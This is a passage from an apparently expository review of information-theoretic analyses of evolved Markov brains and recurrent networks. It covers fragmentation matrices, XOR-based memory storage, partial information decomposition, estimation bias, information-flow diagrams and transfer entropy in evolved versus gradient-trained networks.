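The n-back task is a good first test because the experimenter knows what the network has to remember. The five outputs, o1 to o5, must reproduce the input bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov brains with eight hidden nodes, m1 to m8, in 250 runs of 40,000 generations. In every generation, each brain received 25 random sequences of 33 bits, and its score was the proportion of correct outputs. The one-step delay, which is the easiest for Markov brains, evolved first, and the eight-step delay evolved last, building on the mechanisms for the shorter delays. By the end, 100 Markov brains performed the task perfectly.

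A perfect brain has no spare memory, because its eight binary nodes must hold the last eight bits. The nodes and the bits each have 256 possible combinations, so each node pattern must stand for exactly one combination of bits. Every hidden node is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of the other seven, so no node can copy another. This also means that with θ = 1 each output has only one distinct informative set, which consists of the nodes that output depends on.

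The fragmentation matrix for such a brain has five rows, one for each correct output at the next step, and 255 columns. Bohm and colleagues published parts of the matrices for four perfect brains.

| Brain | How the nodes predict the next outputs | Highest fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A single node for each output; m4 predicts o1 | 1 |
| (b) | A single node for each output, but different nodes from (a) | 1 |
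| (c) | m2 and m7 jointly predict o5; single nodes predict the rest | 2 |
| (d) | m1, m3 and m8 jointly predict o3; single nodes predict the rest | 3 |

All four brains have the same architecture, evolved on the same task by the same procedure, and behave identically, so the differences in storage come from chance events in each run. Brain (a) also shows that a network can use its entire memory without encrypting any of its outputs.

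Bohm and colleagues chose the four brains to illustrate a range of complexity, starting with the simplest possible solution. The selection therefore can't show how often each kind of storage evolves, though they describe the arrangement in brain (c) as common among evolved Markov brains.

Brains (a) and (b) have the same fragmentation for every output, but Bohm and colleagues rank (b) as more complex because it passes a bit through an XOR between hidden nodes. The matrix doesn't show this because it has rows only for the bits that are due at the next step. The brain must also hold the bits from 2, 4 and 6 steps ago, and a complete account of its memory would need rows for those too.

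The set of three in brain (d) is probably not a simple extension of the pair in brain (c). If o3 were the XOR of three nodes, any one or two of them would hold no information about it. But Bohm and colleagues point out partial information in this matrix, which suggests a mixed rule, perhaps like the earlier example where one node selects between two others.

### How the XOR pair works

In brain (c), neither m2 nor m7 alone helps predict o5, the bit from eight steps before, but together they determine it. The rule is XOR, and the four combinations of the two nodes' values are equally common.

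| m2 | m7 | o5 | Share of moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each column contains two 0s and two 1s, so each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. Any two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1, so each pair of variables has a joint entropy of 2 bits. All three columns together still contain only four different rows, so their joint entropy is also 2 bits. These values give

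$$I(m_2:o_5) = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$$
$$I(m_7:o_5) = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$$
$$I(\{m_2,m_7\}:o_5) = 2 + 1 - 2 = 1$$

The single nodes score zero and the pair scores one full bit, so the fragmentation of o5 is 2. The information common to all three variables is $I(m_2:o_5) - I(m_2:o_5|m_7) = 0 - 1 = -1$ bit. (The entropies would be the same under the opposite rule, in which o5 is 1 when the two nodes agree.)

In the one-time pad analogy, one node is the scrambled message and the other is the key. The table is symmetrical, so these labels are interchangeable, and knowing any one of the three variables reveals the relationship between the other two. "Encryption" describes only the statistical pattern, since the n-back task does not reward secrecy. The brain needs only a single logic gate that reads both nodes to recover the bit.

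Encrypted storage needs no extra nodes. An XOR pair holds two bits in two nodes, because the key is itself made from input bits that the brain has to remember. Keeping two copies of one bit, however, would leave six nodes for the other seven bits, so a perfect brain cannot keep copies in eight-node n-back. The absence of copies in the four brains is therefore not evidence about whether evolution would produce them if there were room. Repeating the experiment with 12 hidden nodes could test this and would require searching at most 4,095 sets.

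### Where smearedness and fragmentation disagree

Smearedness and fragmentation both measure how widely a network spreads its information, but they can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose a network stores a one-bit feature as two copies, one in each of two nodes. Each node holds 1 bit about the feature, so the overlap between them is min(1, 1) = 1. Either node is enough to predict the feature, so the fragmentation is 1. If the network stores the bit as an XOR pair instead, each node alone holds 0 bits about the feature, so the overlap is min(0, 0) = 0. Both nodes are needed to predict the feature, so the fragmentation is 2. The copies are therefore more spread out than the XOR pair when measured by smearedness, but less spread out when measured by fragmentation.

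| How the network stores one bit | Bits in each node | Overlap between nodes | Fragmentation (θ = 1) | Distinct informative sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one node | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| As two copies | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| As three copies | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| As an XOR pair | 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| In three nodes, one of which selects between the others | 0, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.19 | 3 | 1 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

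An overlap of zero can mean that the bit is in one node, in an XOR pair or nowhere. Fragmentation distinguishes these cases but has the same value whether there is one copy of the bit or ten, so finding backup copies also requires counting the distinct informative sets. Fragmentation also treats each feature separately and doesn't measure how many features share a node, which smearedness also covers.

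The disagreement affects how to interpret the 2018 ranking by Hintze and colleagues, in which Markov brains were the least smeared and RNNs the most. If those Markov brains used their logic gates to encrypt some features, their low scores would partly reflect memories that smearedness can't detect, as well as memories confined to single nodes. The RNNs' high scores could make their memories seem more fragmented than they are. A network with a clear copy of every feature in every node would have the highest possible overlap between nodes but a fragmentation of 1 for every feature.

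There is no direct evidence that this happened. Bohm and colleagues found encryption on n-back, where memory is scarce, whereas the 2018 brains played block catching with ten hidden nodes. Calculating fragmentation for those ten-node networks would settle the question for the Markov brains, and would require checking only 1,023 sets of nodes per network. For the RNNs and LSTMs, it would also require a rule for grouping continuous values.

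### Did the field need another measure?

In the anonymous reviews that *Entropy* published with the paper by Bohm and colleagues, one reviewer questioned whether the new method was needed. The reviewer wrote that dozens of techniques already exist for analysing systems of many variables, and gave examples from neuroscience, genetics, machine learning and information theory. The submitted draft discussed none of them. The reviewer found the method's benefit largely unclear without a comparison of results, but accepted that the comparison could wait for a future paper. The reviewer also noted that information theorists often use "synergy" for what the paper calls encryption. The second reviewer saw potential in the idea but found the presentation of the theory too confusing to judge the experiments.

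In the introduction to the published version, Bohm and colleagues respond that many existing tools are limited to information in single units, or to recordings of a few neurons, from which it is hard to separate cause from correlation. Their method requires the joint state of all the nodes at each moment, which researchers always have for a simulated brain but rarely for a living one. They say the closest existing method is reconstructability analysis, which looks for the simplest multivariate model that explains a set of data. They kept the term "encryption" and added that others use the term "synergy".

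This answers the complaint about missing references better than the one about missing comparisons, because the paper's methods don't include running a rival technique on the same brains. Fragmentation analysis combines ordinary mutual information with an exhaustive search, so the mathematics isn't new either. Its practical advantage is that it identifies particular nodes, which the experimenter can then examine or disable. The growing number of measures is a wider problem. A reviewer of Rosas's *Characterising high-order interdependence via entropic conjugation* remarked that several leading measures of this kind had lacked a common foundation.

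### Partial information decomposition

The most developed alternative is partial information decomposition, which divides the information two variables carry about a third into separate parts. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, illustrate the parts with three imaginary neurons that respond to a screen. The screen is equally likely to show nothing, a small bar on one side, a small bar on the other, or a long bar across both. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to anything on the first side, and neuron 3 to anything on the second.

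Neurons 1 and 2 always respond identically, so their information about the screen is redundant. Each gives 1 bit, and together they still give 1 bit. Neurons 1 and 3 each give 1 bit about a different side, and together they give the full 2 bits, so their information is unique. If we add a fourth neuron that fires only when the screen shows a small bar, its response is the XOR of neurons 1 and 3. Neither of them predicts it alone, but together they predict it perfectly, so their information about it is synergistic.

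This example also shows that a fragmentation of 2 doesn't prove encryption. Identifying the picture on the screen takes two neurons, but neurons 1 and 3 each carry half of the information on their own. Only the single-node columns of the fragmentation matrix distinguish the two cases. They would contain 0.5 for the picture on the screen and 0 for the fourth neuron.

For two nodes A and B and a feature Y, partial information decomposition requires the parts to add up as follows:

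$$I(A:Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_A$$
$$I(B:Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_B$$
$$I(\{A,B\}:Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_A + \text{unique}_B + \text{synergistic}$$

There are three equations and four unknown parts, but in extreme cases the equations still determine every part, provided none can be negative. For an XOR pair, the first two equations both sum to 0, so the redundant and unique parts are 0 and the synergistic part is 1 bit. For two copies, all three equations sum to 1 bit, so the redundant part must be 1 bit and the others 0.

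Most cases are less clear. If A and B are independent random bits and Y is 1 only when both are 1, each node holds 0.31 bits about Y and the pair holds 0.81 bits. The equations then imply that the synergistic part exceeds the redundant part by 0.19 bits, but without a further definition, the redundant part could be anything from 0 to 0.31 bits.

The standard measure of information common to all three variables can't narrow that range, because it equals the redundant part minus the synergistic part. In this example it is −0.19 bits wherever in the range the redundant part lies. A value of zero could mean that a network has neither redundancy nor synergy, or equal amounts of both.

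Several researchers have proposed definitions of redundancy. According to Wibral and colleagues, the field agrees on three basic requirements, at least for two inputs. The order of the nodes must not affect the redundancy. The redundancy of a node with itself must equal its ordinary mutual information with the feature. Including another node must never increase the redundancy. More than one definition meets these requirements, and some of the additional requirements that researchers have proposed contradict each other.

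Wibral and colleagues favour a definition by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues. Under this definition, node A has unique information about Y if Alice, who sees only A, can design a bet on Y that Bob, who sees only node B, will lose on average. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore assume that the unique part depends only on how A relates to Y and how B relates to Y. It is the lowest value of $I(A:Y|B)$ across all joint distributions that preserve those two relationships. The other parts follow from the three equations, and none can be negative.

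Bohm and colleagues avoid the approach because, in their view, it relies on a quantity called specific information, which its designers kept from going negative by giving up additivity. Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister identified the problem in 1999. Suppose a first observation raises the probability that a block is large from 1/2 to 3/4, and a second one brings it back to 1/2. A measure that counts every change of belief as positive gives 0.19 bits for the first observation and 0.21 for the second, although the observer has learned nothing from the two together. A measure that counts the reduction in uncertainty gives 0.19 and −0.19 bits, which correctly add up to zero, but one of the values is negative.

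The flaw doesn't undermine every version of partial information decomposition. The definition that Wibral and colleagues favour uses conditional mutual information and doesn't depend on counting changes of belief, but it handles only two inputs. Each input can be a set of nodes, so one could compare m1 with the pair m3 and m8 in brain (d). A full decomposition over eight nodes, however, would need an extension that was still under development in 2014. Fragmentation applies to any number of nodes and doesn't rely on disputed definitions.

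In exchange, fragmentation provides less detail than partial information decomposition. For the three-node rule in the θ example, it shows that perfect prediction needs all three nodes, but not how much of the information in any two of them is redundant or synergistic. For the XOR pair in brain (c), the choice between the two methods makes no difference. Partial information decomposition would find 1 bit of synergy, which Bohm and colleagues call encryption.

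### How much of the information could be chance

Estimates of mutual information from recorded data tend to be too high, because random coincidences in a limited sample look like relationships. Wibral and colleagues warn that estimating probabilities by simple counting almost inevitably causes serious bias, and fragmentation analysis uses this method. The bias is worst for large sets of nodes, because more of their patterns occur only once in the recording, and any such pattern seems to predict the feature perfectly.

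For a set of nodes with K possible patterns, a feature with L possible values and N recorded moments, a standard approximation of the bias in bits is

$$\frac{(K-1)(L-1)}{2N \ln 2}$$

In the n-back experiment, the researchers recorded nothing during the first eight steps of each 33-bit sequence. That leaves 25 steps in each of 25 sequences, or 625 moments. The paper's methods section gives no larger number for the final analysis, so 625 is the best available figure. The following table shows how much information a set of nodes would appear to hold about an unrelated random bit with 625 moments of data.

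| Nodes in the set | Possible patterns | Apparent information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.29 |

The approximation is rough for the eight-node set, because each pattern occurs only 2.4 times on average. Calculating the expected value directly, with all patterns equally likely, gives about 0.35 bits, so the eight nodes together could appear to hold that much information about something they don't store.

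This problem does not affect the published n-back results. The smallest sets that Bohm and colleagues found contain one to three nodes, for which the bias is below 0.01 bits, and they hold a full bit about their outputs. The two zeros in the XOR pair are just as reliable. Low thresholds are more likely to cause errors. With θ = 0.25, the eight-node set would wrongly count as informative about an unrelated bit, and the analysis would give a positive fragmentation value instead of the correct −1. Intermediate shades in the columns for large sets may also be partly due to bias.

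Recording more data reduces the bias, and this is easy with simulated networks. With 10,000 sequences instead of 25, there would be 250,000 recorded moments, and the bias for eight nodes would fall below 0.001 bits. One can also repeat the calculation on control data with no real relationship, as Wibral and colleagues recommend in general terms. For example, one can shuffle the feature's values at random and measure how much information remains. Bohm and colleagues tested their block-catching agents on every combination of three block sizes, two directions and 20 starting positions, so the recorded frequencies are exact for that task rather than estimates from a random sample.

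The problem returns quickly in larger networks. With 625 moments, a set of 12 nodes would appear to hold more than 0.9 bits of information about an unrelated random bit, because most of the set's 4,096 possible patterns would occur once or never. Even with 250,000 moments, a set of 20 nodes would appear to hold nearly 0.9 bits.

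## How a memory moves through a network over time

The fragmentation matrix for n-back shows which nodes hold a bit just before the network has to output it. By then the bit may have passed through several other nodes. To trace its path, Bohm and colleagues apply the same analysis from one time step to the next, using the network's own nodes as the features, and draw the result as a flow diagram.

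### From a matrix to a flow diagram

The rows of the new matrix are the outputs and hidden nodes at time t. The columns are all the non-empty sets of sensors and hidden nodes at time t−1. An n-back brain has one sensor, eight hidden nodes and five outputs, so the matrix has 13 rows and 511 columns. (The paper gives 9 by 8,192, which swaps the predicted nodes and the predictors.)

With θ = 1 (perfect prediction), the researchers find every distinct informative set for each node and draw an arrow to the node from each member of these sets. The number beside each arrow is the share of the node's entropy that the member accounts for by itself. A member whose number is 0 can still be necessary, as when a node is the XOR of two members and neither gives any information about it alone.

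Some nodes have more than one informative set. In one block-catching brain, sensors i2 and i4 and hidden node m4 together perfectly predict the next state of m4, but so do i2, m4 and m7. The arrows from i2 and m4 are black, which marks these nodes as necessary, because they belong to both sets. The arrows from i4 and m7 are red because either node could complete the set.

Checking the wiring for missing connections can rule out some of these ambiguous arrows, but it didn't here because the brain had connections that could support both sets.

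A node can be connected to another node and perfectly predict its value without affecting it, because a gate's output may not depend on all of its inputs. The diagram can also omit a real influence. Suppose a gate computes the AND of a sensor and a hidden node, and the sensor is always on when the hidden node is 1. The hidden node alone then predicts the output perfectly, so the diagram has no arrow from the sensor, even though switching the sensor off while the hidden node is 1 would change the output.

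Black arrows are more reliable than red ones. In a deterministic brain with every node recorded, the nodes that determine another node always predict it perfectly, so at least one distinct informative set contains only real causes. A node that belongs to every distinct informative set must therefore be a real cause. A red arrow may not come from a real cause. To find out whether it does, a researcher can change one node while holding the others fixed, or work out the result from the gates' tables.

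These problems don't arise in perfect n-back brains, where each hidden node, like each output, has only one distinct informative set.

### Counting the arrows

Bohm and colleagues define flow complexity as the total number of arrows in the diagram. They conjecture that it is a proxy for the complexity of the computation, and also use it to study how badly mutations damage a network.

In a perfect n-back brain, each of the 13 predicted nodes needs at least one arrow, so there are at least 13 arrows. Any others come from nodes with a fragmentation above 1. Bohm and colleagues list these nodes for two of the four brains from the previous section and describe an XOR cycle in a third, which gives the following totals.

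| Brain | Nodes with more than one incoming arrow | Flow complexity |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | None | 13 |
| (b) | Hidden nodes in one XOR cycle | At least 15 |
| (c) | m3, m7, m8 and o5, with two arrows each | 17 |
| (d) | m1 with two arrows; m5, m6, m8 and o3 with three each | 22 |

Brain (d) therefore has 9 more arrows than brain (a), although both produce exactly the same outputs. The count is a crude measure because it gives an arrow that carries a full bit the same weight as one that contributes only in combination with another. It may also include red arrows that represent no influence at all.

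### A delay line that uses XOR

The flow diagram of brain (c) explains how m2 and m7 come to hold the bit for output o5 jointly. The bit arrives in m6, and three rules move it from there to the output. Each rule uses the values from the previous step:

- m2 copies m6.
- m7 takes the XOR of m2 and m6.
- o5 takes the XOR of m2 and m7.

If $x_t$ is the bit in m6 at time t, then m2 holds $x_t$ one step later, while m6 already holds the next bit, $x_{t+1}$. At the following step, m7 holds the XOR of the two, and m2 has moved on to $x_{t+1}$. Combining m7 with m2 removes $x_{t+1}$ again:

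$$o_5(t+3) = (x_t \oplus x_{t+1}) \oplus x_{t+1} = x_t$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR. The next bit serves as a key that first scrambles the stored bit and then recovers it. The following table shows what happens when the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 passes through m6. A dash marks a value that depends on bits from before the string.

| Step | m6 | m2 | m7 | o5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
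| 2 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first bit, 1, is in m6 at step 1 and in m2 at step 2. At step 3, m2 holds the second bit, 0, and m7 holds 1 because the first two bits differ. The first bit cannot be read from either node alone. At step 4, o5 combines the 0 and the 1 and outputs 1, the correct answer.

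Recording only m6 would give the string itself, and recording only m2 would give it one step late. A recording of m7 would read 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which shows only whether each bit differs from the one before. At any single moment, m7 therefore doesn't reveal the bit that o5 is about to output, and neither does m2, which holds an earlier bit.

Over several steps, the encryption is much weaker than the comparison with a one-time pad suggests. Anyone who understood what m7 holds and knew that the string began with 1 could work out the next six bits from the differences. Someone who didn't know the first bit would have only two candidates, the string and the same string with every bit flipped. A true one-time pad uses a fresh random key for every bit of the message, whereas here each bit is the key for the bit before it and is then encrypted by the bit after it.

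The XOR cycle has no storage advantage over simple copying. Copying from m6 to m2, then to m7 and o5, would take equally long and use the same three hidden nodes, but it would need three arrows instead of five. Bohm and colleagues call the XOR method cumbersome but report that it was not rare. Selection did not act directly against it, because the score depended only on correct outputs.

### A formal definition of information flow

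Testing each node separately makes the first bit seem to disappear at step 3 and return at step 4. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) set out to define information flow so that it cannot disappear and then return. They require that if no connection in a network carries information about a message at one moment, none carries it later. They call this the broken telephone property, after the children's game.

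The simplest definition is that a connection carries information about a message M if the value on it shares information with M. This definition fails for XOR. Suppose one node sends the XOR of M and a random bit Z, another sends Z, and a third combines the two to recover M. Neither value alone shares information with M. The last stage of the delay line in brain (c) works this way, with $x_t$ as the message and $x_{t+1}$ as the random bit.

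Conditioning on one other connection solves this case but fails when two random bits scramble the message, because both are needed to unscramble it. Conditioning on all the other connections at once fails if the scrambled message and the key each travel over two connections. The duplicate of each value already provides everything the value could add, so every connection scores zero. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore allow any selection of other connections. A connection E carries information about M if there is some set $\mathcal{E}'$ of other connections at the same moment for which

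$$I(M:X(E)|X(\mathcal{E}')) > 0$$

where $X$ stands for the values on the connections. They prove that this definition has the broken telephone property. They also prove that whenever a node's output depends on the message, an unbroken path of such connections leads to that node from the input.

An odd consequence is that the key counts as carrying the message. At step 3 of the example, the connection from m2 to o5 carries information about the first bit, although m2 holds the second bit, which came from m6 and doesn't depend on the first. Venkatesh and colleagues call a node like m2 an orphan, because flow leaves it but doesn't enter it. They argue that no measure based on observation alone can avoid this. The scrambled bit and the key have the same statistical relationship to the message, so a measure that counts one must count the other.

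In the flow diagrams of Bohm and colleagues, m2 and m7 also have equal status, with an arrow from each to o5. An arrow means that one node helps to predict the next state of another, whatever that state represents, and the diagram pools all the recorded steps. Venkatesh and colleagues instead choose a message and follow it through copies of the network, one for each time step. Their method can therefore show where a particular bit is at step 3, which a reader of a flow diagram has to work out from the arrows. It takes a similar amount of computation, since checking one connection can require testing every selection of the others. Once the connections have been checked, the algorithm in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* traces the paths quickly.

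Neither approach shows what would happen if someone changed a node. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) give two counterexamples in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*. A node can carry a lot of information about a message but have no effect on the output because all its outgoing weights are zero. A node can also control whether the message gets through without carrying any information about it.

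They then tested how often this matters in practice, using feedforward classifiers trained on biased data. They measured how much information about a protected attribute, such as race or gender, flowed along each connection. Removing connections with larger flows reduced the bias in the output more. Observed flow was thus a useful guide to which connections mattered in these networks, although the networks had no memory from one time step to the next.

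Ay and Polani had proposed a definition based on interventions in 2008. As *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) presents it, the information flow from U to V is, for variables with separate states,

$$I(U \to V) = \sum_u p(u) \sum_v p(v|do(u)) \log_2 \frac{p(v|do(u))}{\sum_{u'} p(u')\,p(v|do(u'))}$$

where $do(u)$ means that the experimenter sets U to the value u, whatever would normally determine it. A node that merely mirrors the real cause scores zero, because setting it changes nothing.

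The information flow from one node of an XOR pair is also zero. If an experimenter sets m2 to 0, o5 equals m7, and if the experimenter sets m2 to 1, o5 is the opposite of m7. In both cases o5 is 1 half the time, so the flow from m2 to o5 is 0 bits, even though o5 gives the wrong answer half the time. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) gives Ay and Polani's fuller version, in which the experimenter also fixes other nodes. With m7 fixed too, the flow from m2 to o5 is 1 bit. Interventions can distinguish causes from coincidences, but finding an encrypted memory still requires examining nodes in combination.

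### Block catching over the whole trial and its last quarter

On n-back, the network does the same thing at every step, but in block catching the agent has to gather information first and act on it later, so the flow of information could change during a trial. Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov brains on this task in 250 runs of 20,000 generations each. In their version, the agent had to catch blocks two units wide and right-moving blocks three units wide, and avoid all others. They recorded 31 steps for each of the 120 combinations of block size, direction and starting position, which gives 3,720 moments.

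Each brain was analysed twice, once with the whole recording and once with only the last quarter of every trial. The published results cover three brains with perfect scores, chosen to represent low, intermediate and high complexity.

| Brain | Whole trial | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Uses all four sensors and two hidden nodes | No arrows from the sensors; m3 controls the motors |
| Intermediate | Uses three sensors and six hidden nodes | Simpler, but still uses sensors; m3 predicts the block's direction |
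| Complex | Uses all eight hidden nodes; signals take up to five steps from sensors to motors; m2 and m4 feed back into each other | Signals reach the motors directly or through one hidden node; the loop between m2 and m4 is gone |

In all three brains, the flow is simpler in the last quarter of the trial. Bohm and colleagues conclude that the agent uses complex processing early in the trial to identify the block, then a simpler process to carry out the decision. They compare this to a pianist who needs less and less feedback from eyes and ears while learning a piece.

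However, part of the simplification follows from the method. A set of nodes that predicts another node perfectly in all 3,720 moments also does so in any subset of them. Shortening the recording can therefore lower a node's fragmentation but never raise it, even if the brain works the same way throughout. The total number of arrows can increase only if more sets become equally good predictors. A fairer test would compare the last quarter with the first, since both contain about the same number of moments. The disappearance of all sensor arrows in the simple brain is striking, but without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the general trend reflects a change in processing.

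### Perfect agents with incomplete records

Bohm and colleagues also calculated how much information the hidden nodes held about the block's size, its direction, whether the agent should catch it, and combinations of these. They didn't expect complete information over the whole trial, because the agent needs time to identify the block. But even in the last quarter, the hidden nodes of these perfect agents lacked complete information about many of the features, including size. Some of the information increased late in the trial, and shortening the recording doesn't by itself guarantee an increase.

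They offer two explanations. The agent may store information in the environment by moving to a position where its sensors keep receiving the pattern it needs. Or it may classify the block, choose a movement, and then lose the information that led to the decision. An agent could also do both.

The simple brain shows how hard it is to tell them apart. In the last quarter, its agent keeps blocks two units wide over its blind spot and all the blocks it avoids out of view, so all four sensors are off in both cases. Right-moving blocks three units wide cover only i3, the sensor just to the right of the blind spot. Sensor i3 is therefore on for one of the six types of block and has an entropy of 0.65 bits, while the other three sensors never switch on.

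The sensors thus give the same reading for a small block that the agent is about to catch and a large one that it is about to avoid. Bohm and colleagues report that at this stage the hidden nodes hold only the direction of movement for certain. The decision to catch or avoid the block seems to survive only in the agent's position relative to it. If the agent moves along with the block, it will stay underneath a small one and clear of a large one without a further record of size. This fits the second explanation, except that the position preserves the outcome of the decision after the hidden nodes have lost it.

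This agent may still respond to its sensors even though the sensor arrows are missing from its flow diagram. Three of the sensors never change in the last quarter, and a constant sensor can't help predict anything. An agent that would correct its course if the block drifted into view could have the same flow diagram as one that ignored its sensors.

To distinguish between the explanations, an experimenter could move the agent at the start of the last quarter from where it usually is when catching a block to where it usually is when avoiding one, without changing its hidden nodes. If the agent has locked in its movement, it will make the same moves as in the undisturbed trial. If it relies on its position as a memory, it will switch to the moves it normally makes when avoiding a block. The test works only if the agent's moves for catching and avoiding normally differ, which may not be true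 of the simple brain.

One could find out whether the hidden nodes ever held the block's size by calculating their information about it at each of the 31 steps. If they held it and then lost it, the information should rise to the full amount before the agent commits itself and fall afterwards. If the information never reaches the full amount, the agent solved the task without ever holding a complete record of size in its hidden nodes.

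## Evolution and backpropagation compared on the same kind of network

The 2018 comparison of Markov brains, LSTMs and RNNs varied the architecture and kept the training method the same. To isolate the effect of training, a study has to train the same architecture with evolution in some runs and backpropagation in others. Hintze and Adami (2022) did this for a simple recurrent network in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*. Muniz, Lintzmayer and colleagues (2020) had already compared backpropagation with neuroevolution (the use of evolution to optimise neural networks) on five supervised learning problems, although Hintze and Adami believed their own study was the first to examine how the optimiser affects the structure or function of the finished network. The 2020 study used the information plane, a plot of how much information a layer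 holds about the input and about the correct answer. Its networks were feedforward and so had no memory.

### Transfer entropy

Hintze and Adami measured the information that passes between hidden nodes from one time step to the next. Their measure, transfer entropy, is the amount by which one node's present state improves the prediction of another node's next state, over and above what the second node's own present state provides. For nodes i and j,

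$$TE_{i \to j} = I(X^{(j)}_{t+1} : X^{(i)}_t \mid X^{(j)}_t)$$

where $X^{(i)}_t$ is the state of node i at time t. (In general the formula can include a longer history, but Hintze and Adami use one step.)

The following table gives the transfer entropy from a node A to a node B under five rules. A and a third node C each take a fresh random bit at every step.

| How B gets its next state | Transfer entropy from A to B |
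|---|---|
| B copies A | 1 bit |
| B copies A three times out of four and otherwise takes the opposite value | 0.19 bits |
| B switches to the opposite of its own present state | 0 |
| B takes the XOR of A and its own present state | 1 bit |
| B takes the XOR of A and C | 0 |

In the first row, A's present state determines B's next state, and B's present state doesn't help predict it because A's successive bits are unrelated. The transfer entropy from B to A is 0 because B only holds an old bit of A's. In the third row, B's present state already predicts its next state perfectly, so the transfer entropy from A would be 0 even if A switched back and forth in step with B and predicted it perfectly too.

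Like other single-node measures, transfer entropy misses XOR, a weakness that Hintze and Adami acknowledge. In the last row, A and C each transfer 0 bits to B alone but 1 bit together. The remedy, as in fragmentation analysis, is to treat a set of source nodes S as one variable:

$$TE_{S \to j} = I(X^{(j)}_{t+1} : X^{(S)}_t \mid X^{(j)}_t)$$

In a 2020 study, Hintze and Adami measured transfer only between single nodes and found no difference between evolved and gradient-trained RNNs. They later repeated the comparison with sets of nodes to see whether measuring single nodes had hidden a difference.

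### One network, two training methods

The task is related to block catching, but the network identifies blocks without moving. A small block covers two of the four input nodes, and a large one covers three. Each block is on the left or the right and is bright (1) or dark (−1), which makes eight blocks. Uncovered nodes receive 0. A trial lasts four time steps, and the block appears for two successive steps, starting at the first, second or third. If it starts at the first, the network has to remember it through two blank steps. Eight blocks and three timings give 24 trials.

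The RNN has 16 fully connected hidden nodes with the tanh function and eight outputs, one for each block. Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks with each method, and all 100 classified every trial correctly at the end.

| | Evolved | Gradient-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 random networks per run | One random network per run |
| Duration | Over 2,000 generations | 5,000 epochs (passes through the training examples) |
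| How weights change | Each has a 1 per cent chance per generation of a random change with variance 0.1 | All move together in the direction that reduces the error |
| What training rewards | Correct classifications and low squared error | Low squared error |

To calculate entropies, they converted each hidden node's values to 0 if they were below that node's median and 1 if they were above it. Each node is then 1 about half the time, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 1 bit. This prevents differences in the nodes' average activity from affecting the results, but a node that varies by a hundredth counts as much as one that swings between −1 and 1.

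### What "more focused" means

Hintze and Adami measured the transfer from sets of 1 to 15 hidden nodes to a single node outside the set. There are too many combinations to test (three sources and a target can be chosen in 7,280 ways), so they drew 100 at random for each set size in each network.

Larger sets transferred more information in both groups, and the increase was steeper in the evolved networks. Hintze and Adami divided the information transferred by the number of source nodes. The information per node was higher overall in the evolved networks, and it peaked at sets of three there and at sets of two in the gradient-trained networks.

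"More focused" in the title therefore refers to the amount of information each node contributes, not to smaller groups of nodes. The densest transfers in evolved networks come from slightly larger groups.

The position of these peaks also reflects how the source nodes work together. If the nodes merely duplicated each other, adding more would leave the total unchanged, and the information per node would be highest for single nodes. If single nodes transfer 0.1 bits on average and the peak is at three, sets of three must transfer more than 0.3 bits on average, so their members must provide some information jointly that they don't provide separately. This doesn't require XOR, because it also happens with AND, which a single tanh node can compute. In the AND example from the section on fragmentation, each of two random bits holds 0.31 bits about the result and the pair holds 0.81, more than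 twice as much.

Hintze and Adami interpret the results differently. They attribute the evolved networks' greater tolerance of noise to redundancy in larger sets. They also suggest that encryption plays no role in RNNs, citing recordings from macaque brains in which removing neurons from a group reduced its information only gradually. They add that XOR is hard to achieve in this architecture. Redundancy may well dominate in large sets, where information per node falls, but joint information seems to outweigh it in sets of two and three.

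These figures come from only 72 step-to-step transitions per network, three in each of the 24 four-step trials. If the 72 transitions were a random sample, unrelated nodes would appear to transfer about 0.02 bits per node in sets of one, 0.03 in sets of two and 0.05 in sets of three. The 24 trials are the whole task, so the frequencies are exact and this is not a sampling error in the usual sense. But a set of nodes may still predict the target only because its pattern happens to identify the trial. This problem affects both groups of networks, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. The shuffling control mentioned earlier would show how much of each curve comes from coincidence.

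### Transfer and memory

A network can transfer a lot of information unrelated to its memory of the block, and transfer entropy doesn't distinguish this information from the rest. A node that passes on the block's size can score the same as one that passes on an irrelevant detail. The task's timing also complicates the measure, because each block appears on two successive steps. A node that responds to the first appearance helps predict how other nodes will respond to the second, even if no information passes between them.

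To test whether larger transfers mattered more to performance, Hintze and Adami added noise to the weights between the source nodes and the target. They found no correlation between transfer entropy and the resulting loss of performance for any set size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that evolution concentrates memories in the nodes that matter. The evolved RNNs in the 2018 study spread their memories over nearly all their nodes.

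The representation measure R is closer to what is needed, since it covers only information about a chosen feature of the world. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and Hintze (2022), in *Understanding Memories of the Past in the Context of Different Complex Neural Network Architectures*, extended R to separate memories of different past moments. The basic idea can be expressed by choosing the sensor readings from k steps ago as the feature:

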